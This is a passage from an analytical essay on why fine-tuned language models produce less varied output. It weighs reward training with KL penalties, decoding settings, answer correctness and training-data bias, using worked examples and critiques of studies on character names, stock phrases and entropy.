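$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This is the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, except that the sharpening is now part of the model. The table shows the effect on the running example with $\alpha=0.1$, where A's reward is only 0.125 higher than B's although A is 3.5 times as probable.

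| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Equivalent temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 82.9% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A slight preference for familiar answers can thus remove nearly all variety if the penalty is weak. This is the closest match so far to the popular argument, because it favours the most common complete response. In the painted-door sentences, it would make "red" more common, whereas a low token-level temperature made it rarer.

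In long texts, the same bias may make the writing plainer without making it repetitive. In the example of 100-word texts, each word is independently common with probability 60%. With $\alpha=\beta$, that probability rises to 69%, so a typical text has about 31 rare words instead of 40. Two samples would still almost never be identical. Typicality bias of this strength would produce near-copies only where one early choice, such as the subject of a story, determines most of what follows.

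### Why maximising reward reduces variety

Reward training can concentrate a model's output even if annotators don't prefer familiar text. Karouzos and colleagues cite a result by GX-Chen and co-authors (2026) that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty specifies targets with a single peak by construction. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how this can happen. If two answers are equally common in the starting model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better answer gets 73% of their combined probability at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.02$. If their rewards are equal, the two answers keep their starting ratio, so a correct answer that starts 1,000 times rarer than another correct answer stays 1,000 times rarer.

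*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof is that $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, so every response the starting model could produce keeps some probability. This rules out collapse only in the very weak sense that none of those responses becomes impossible. At $\beta=0.01$, the worse of the two answers above would turn up about once in 22,000 draws.

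*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty only as something that counteracts the collapse. Rewards usually apply to one response at a time, so a model that always gives the same good answer gets as much reward as one that alternates between several equally good answers.

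The training steps can then tip the balance towards the answer that is already more common. The average gradient of the reward with respect to an answer's logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\sum_k \pi_k r_k=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's current average reward. Suppose that A and B are both correct and earn 1, C is wrong and earns 0, and the model starts at 70/20/10. The average reward is 0.9, so the upward push is 0.07 for A and 0.02 for B. A gains faster than B although they earn the same reward, because the model produces A more often and so collects more rewards for it. If training acts on the logits directly in small steps, A will have 89% and B 10% by the time C has fallen to 1%. With cross-entropy, by contrast, the push on a token stops when its probability reaches its rate in the data.

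The paper's proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's probability. In the example, this would lead to an even split between A and B. The scaled reward resembles the $1/q$ reward that Wu and colleagues found in the cross-entropy gradient.

The evidence from Olmo 3 on reinforcement learning is mixed. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even though the developers used no KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The amount varied somewhat with the type of reward. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and models rewarded for working code kept 88%. The RL-Zero models also kept practically all of their diversity in stories, but their training didn't reward creative writing, so this is weak evidence of what a reward for good stories would do. In Instruct, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity on one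 set of school mathematics problems.

### Variety that was mostly error

Lower diversity partly results from better answers. If a base model gets a problem right half the time and its wrong answers are all different, a model that has learned to solve the problem will look much more repetitive. On one set of school mathematics problems, single-answer accuracy rose from 56% for Olmo 3's base model to 93% for the Think model.

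To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct answers, on six tasks where a program could check them. They estimated that genuine narrowing accounted for more than 80% of the lost diversity on an instruction-following test, around 60% on the mathematics problems and less than 10% on one set of programming problems. Fewer than 2% of the base model's first attempts at those programming problems worked, so most of its variety was among incorrect answers.

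Base models also produce low-quality output on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten responses per prompt from two versions of Llama-3-8B. The base model gave 8.1 distinct responses on average and the fine-tuned version 2.6. Average quality, as scored by a separate model, was 1.3 for the base model and 7.6 for the fine-tuned version. Some of the base model's distinct responses were presumably just poor ones. Ahmed and Elafifi recovered some diversity by raising their fine-tuned model's temperature to 1.5, but the average quality of a single answer fell by 0.8 points on a ten-point scale.

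Error can't explain everything, though, because people can answer an opinion question differently without being wrong. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of a described person, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57% of combinations, all 50 answers were the same. When they pooled the answers of 100 such personas to estimate public opinion, the estimate's total variation distance from the real survey was 0.46. Asking GPT-4o once for the whole distribution reduced the distance to 0.22.

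### Favourites that are rare elsewhere

A model can repeat itself without reverting to common text. In the Olmo 3 stories, the score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's low score on wording may be partly due to loops, which are frequent at low temperatures. Even so, simply favoring the most common phrases would not have moved the scores in this direction.

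Models can also repeat unusual content. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that current models, when given little direction, keep returning to a few names, places and occupations, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The name is uncommon in literature and web text. In the study, just under 4% of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained at least one of eleven unusual words typical of the models' stories. Olmo 3's own stories drew on this small group of training stories far more heavily than its share of the data would suggest.

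A preference for text that is common in the pretraining data can't easily explain Elias. Reward training could, because $e^{r/\beta}$ can raise the probability of a rare answer as readily as that of a common one. In the running example, if C's reward were 0.5 higher than the other two and $\beta$ were 0.1, C would rise from 10% to 94%. The study suggests that post-training may favour stories with inoffensive subjects, but leaves this for future work. The 4% is an average over all the stories in the data, and the share could be higher among stories written in response to a bare request, which is the comparable context.

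Fine-tuned models also favour particular answers when asked for a random number. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured 42, while the five other fine-tuned families they tested favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. If all of them had given the most common answer in broadly similar web text, they should have agreed more often. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

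## How to tell which cause produced an observed reversion

The name or phrase a chatbot uses most often looks the same whether it comes from the training text, pretraining, the decoding rule or post-training. Separating these causes requires five measurements of how often the same name or phrase appears. One is its rate in comparable training text, and the other four are its rates in output from the base model and the assistant, each with sampling and with greedy decoding.

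### The amplification ratio

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, divides a pattern's rate in a model's output by its rate in the training corpus and calls the result the amplification ratio:

$$A=\frac{\text{rate in the output}}{\text{rate in the training text}}$$

A ratio of 1 indicates inheritance and a ratio above 1 indicates amplification. Unlike the collision ratio, it follows a single pattern.

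| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training text | The ratio is about 1 for both the sampled base model and the sampled assistant |
| Objective or imperfect fit | The ratio already differs from 1 for the sampled base model |
| Decoding | Greedy output has a different ratio from sampled output of the same model |
| Post-training | The sampled assistant has a different ratio from the sampled base model |

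Suppose that the main character has a certain name in 5% of comparable stories. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Text | Stories with the name | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable training stories | 5% | 1 |
| Base model, sampled | 6% | 1.2 |
| Base model, greedy | 100% | 20 |
| Assistant, sampled | 60% | 12 |
| Assistant, greedy | 100% | 20 |

The sampled assistant's ratio of 12 is the product of a factor of 1.2 from pretraining and a factor of 10 from post-training. Decoding by plain sampling doesn't change the ratio.

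The factor of 1.2 could easily be chance. With 1,000 stories of each kind, a gap of one percentage point or more would appear about a third of the time even if the true rates were equal. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5% and 6% would require about 8,000 stories of each kind. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* suggests a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "human" and "model" and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. It also warns that with a million texts nearly every difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more.

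The factor of 1.2, if real, could come from either the training objective or imperfect fit. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the measurement with larger models and more training data. An error from imperfect fit should generally shrink, while a bias in the loss itself would remain.

Greedy output is the least informative. Under greedy decoding, the base model returns the name every time, whether its probability is 6% or 60%, if no other name is more probable. A study that used only greedy output would therefore miss the tenfold effect of post-training. If the name had a probability of 6% and another had 7%, greedy decoding would never return the first, and its ratio would be 0. A greedy rate is also useful only across many different prompts, since each prompt yields a single story.

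A moderately low temperature can also mislead. Suppose the name is a single token and every other name has a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the base model's 6% becomes 12% and the assistant's 60% becomes 90%. A researcher who tested the base model only at this temperature would find a ratio of 2.4 and might blame pretraining for an excess that comes mostly from decoding.

### Choosing comparable text

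Long contexts almost never repeat in a corpus, so researchers usually have to compare texts of the same kind instead of texts that follow the same words. With a base model, they can avoid this problem by sampling without a prompt, as *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* did with Wikipedia. To study stories, researchers could sample whole documents from a base model and run the same fiction classifier on the samples and the corpus. The classifier's mistakes would then affect both sets of texts in roughly the same way.

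*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* used a classifier to find fiction in Olmo 3's training data. On a test set that was half fiction, the classifier found 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it selected were not fiction. The web contains a smaller proportion of fiction than the test set. If one document in ten were fiction and the error rates stayed the same, about three-quarters of the selected text would be something else, and a name's true rate in fiction could be up to four times the measured one. An error that large would invalidate a comparison between 5% and 6%, but it matters much less for "Elias", which occurred 4 times per million words in the selected web fiction and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories.

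Another drawback of counts per million words is that they depend on how often each story repeats its hero's name. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the generated stories, and those stories used it about six times each. The share of stories that contain a name is easier to interpret.

A fair comparison also needs human text of the same kind as the model's. An assistant given the prompt "Write a story" is answering a request, but most fiction on the web wasn't written in response to one. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) comes closer by taking prompts and human stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, then giving models the same prompts.

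### Prompts, hidden settings and measures of variety

A base model treats a prompt as the beginning of a document, so it might continue "Write a story" with a word limit and a deadline, as in a school exercise. The same prompt can therefore give the base model and the assistant different tasks. One alternative is to give both models the opening of a human-written story and compare their continuations with the writer's own. But this takes the assistant out of its usual chat format, which may hide some of the effect of post-training.

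Changing the prompt can have as much effect as changing the model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* had models write stories with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program then drew one of the sets. The chance that two characters from different points in the collection shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.8% on average, although the models were unchanged. An amplification ratio therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

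Commercial interfaces may also remove improbable tokens without the user's knowledge. In the example where every other name has a probability of 1%, keeping only the 40 most probable tokens would raise the base model's 6% to 13%. If an interface reports token probabilities, researchers can check for this by comparing them with how often each token appears over many calls, but only if the reported probabilities come from before the cut. Without this check, they can attribute the result only to the model and its interface together. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which they can run with known settings.

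The choice of pattern matters too, because a measure of how varied the wording is within each story can miss repetition that readers notice at once, such as every story having the same hero. In the character-name study, the most effective method reduced name collisions by 95%, but Distinct-2, the proportion of two-word sequences that are different, only changed from 0.976 to 0.970.

Plots can repeat in the same way. *Echoes in AI* (2025) examined 100 continuations by GPT-4 of a Franz Kafka short story and argued that measures of vocabulary can't quantify plot repetition, because they would detect the frequent word "bakery" but not the same event described in different words. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, annotators chose which of two stories was closer in narrative to a third, and their choices showed that model-written stories were consistently more alike than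 human ones. Changing the temperature did little to narrow this gap, which is evidence against decoding as the main cause.

### What documented cases can identify

Two other studies use probabilities to study variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined how models distribute probability over acceptable answers. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, compared the entropy of generated essays with that of human language. The table shows which of the five measurements each study provides.

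| Study | Baseline text | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* | Held-out text from the training source | Sampled, truncated and beam output | None |
| Mahapatra | Whole training corpus or a substitute | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7 |
| *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* | Novels, web fiction and post-training stories | None | Generated stories |
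| *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* | Birth registries | None | Generated stories |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | None | Ranking of tokens, for some models | Several temperatures and cut-offs |
| Scharringhausen | Mixed American English | None | Temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5 |

#### Character names

In the character-name study, the most frequent name accounted for 20.9% of a model's named characters on average. The clearest comparison with real people is in French, where "Leo" made up 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of births registered in 2020. The first share is about 24 times the second, but this ratio doesn't measure how much the model amplified the name's frequency in its training text, because novelists don't choose names as parents do and a birth registry isn't training text. The study therefore shows strong concentration but can't establish its cause.

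In the lighthouse study, "Elias" was about 600 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the web fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data, and about 46 times as frequent as in the stories from its post-training data. Only one of the four models that generated the stories is Olmo 3, but the eleven favourite words were common in the output of all four. Ratios this large can't result from models simply imitating the average training story.

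The training data also provides some evidence about which training stage was responsible. At least one of the eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference optimisation and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. These rates rise through post-training but stay far below the 88.3% in the models' output. For preference pairs, the study counted only the preferred story, so the rates don't show whether lighthouse stories were preferred more often than they were rejected.

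Without a rate for the base model, researchers can't rule out that the excess arose before post-training. They could check by measuring the rate in the published copies of Olmo 3 from each training stage.

#### Headings, lists and stock phrases

Mahapatra comes closest to the full design, with four pairs of base models and assistants. The study counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 essays from each model. The table gives the mean amplification ratio across these features.

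| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 |
| Mistral, 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't cause the characteristic style of AI writing. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the mean ratio rose in three of the four pairs, nearly thirteenfold in one, and a test on 24 features can easily miss a large effect when a few features dominate the mean.

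The OLMo assistant's ratio for headings was about 2,100, which accounts for more than four-fifths of its mean ratio. The ratio for headings is high because they were extremely rare in the sample of Dolma, the corpus Mahapatra used as the baseline for OLMo. Headings were about 800 times as common in the sample of the Pile, so the same output measured against the Pile would have had a ratio of about 2.6.

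Neither corpus is comparable with essays. A ratio against a whole corpus mixes two things:

$$\frac{\text{output}}{\text{whole corpus}}=\frac{\text{comparable text}}{\text{whole corpus}}\times\frac{\text{output}}{\text{comparable text}}$$

Only the last factor is amplification. If numbered lists were ten times as common in explanatory articles as in the whole corpus, a model that copied explanatory articles perfectly would have a ratio of 10. The same problem also makes features look suppressed. On average, the models used semicolons at about 3% of the baseline rate. But semicolons were six times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, presumably because the Pile contains a lot of computer code, so part of the apparent loss is the difference between essays and code.

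Mahapatra's explanation is that models learn the correct probabilities in context, but people mostly ask them for formal explanations, which contain more headings and lists than other text. Once a list has begun, more list items become likely. If this is right, much of the effect is inherited from that kind of text, and the ratios should fall towards 1 when the baseline is similar essays.

The base-model figures have further problems. The base models received the same instructions as the assistants, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work, and may not have treated them as requests. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would also have amplified whatever was already probable, and the study has no measurements from plain sampling or greedy decoding to show how much.

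A mean ratio near 1 isn't good evidence of a match either, because overuse of some features can offset underuse of others. Mahapatra trained a small model with a strong extra reward for high entropy. Its mean ratio was 0.78, much closer to 1 than those of the commercial assistants. But it was far worse at predicting held-out text than the same model trained without the reward, with a perplexity of 786 compared with 48, and several of the features never appeared in its output.

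#### Uneven probabilities over valid answers

Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute lost variety to two kinds of miscalibration in the next-token distribution. Their "order calibration" fails when a model ranks unacceptable tokens above acceptable ones. Their "shape calibration" fails when the model doesn't spread its probability evenly over all valid answers. If $V$ is the set of valid answers and $\tilde p$ is the model's distribution over them, their measure of diversity is

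$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

Their measure reaches 1 only for an even spread. In the running example, a model that exactly matched the 70/20/10 split in its training text would score 0.74. A model can therefore be marked down for reproducing human habits accurately. They say their use of "calibration" isn't the usual one.

Separating the order in which a model ranks tokens from the shape of its probability distribution still helps to diagnose a decoder. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, the researchers gave a cut-off rule the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. With a suitable temperature, this rule produced only valid answers and spread them evenly. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first but given them very uneven probabilities.

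Good and bad tokens were harder to separate by rank in stories. The researchers forced Qwen3.5-35B to use different tokens after the opening word "In", let it finish each story greedily, and had a language model score the results. A story beginning "In Obsidian City" got full marks, although the model had ranked the forced token 201st. A non-English token ranked 508th led to a poor story, while "Darth", ranked 35,007th, led to another with full marks. Cutting off the low-probability tail therefore removes good openings along with bad ones, and raising the temperature makes both more likely.

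These results make it unlikely that the decoding rule alone causes the lack of variety, since no setting of the usual rules restored variety without allowing more invalid text. The researchers included some base models when they measured token rankings, but they had no rates from training text, and they leave open whether the problem comes from pretraining or a later stage.

GPT-5.5 also reportedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" repeatedly when asked for a random city. Like "Elias", this is unlikely to be the most frequent answer in ordinary text.

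#### Lower entropy than human language

Scharringhausen had 18 models, mostly instruction-tuned, write essays on subjects such as countries, apples and mammals. Their combined output at temperatures up to 1 had an estimated entropy of 0.618 bits per word, compared with 0.716 for written American English and 1.255 for transcribed speech. These figures are too low to be bits per word, since the loss Braverman and colleagues measured for GPT-2 on human text corresponds to about 4.6 bits per word. The method seems to work with short strings of characters, so they are more plausibly bits per character.

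The two kinds of human language differ from each other more than five times as much as the models differ from written English, which shows how much the baseline matters. Essays on a few subjects would probably have lower entropy than a mixed corpus even if people had written them. The combined output also contains essays on the same subjects by many models at several temperatures, which adds repetition.

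Scharringhausen found no clear effect of temperature on entropy. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1, the entropy estimates ranged from 0.433 to 0.475 for one group of models and from 0.530 to 0.587 for the other. But short strings of characters mostly reflect spelling and common words, so they may not show a change in which subjects or names a model chooses. At a temperature of 1.5 the estimates were negative, which is impossible for this kind of entropy. The results are therefore weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter. Because the study only compares assistants with human text, it can't identify the cause of the lower entropy, which Scharringhausen leaves to later research.
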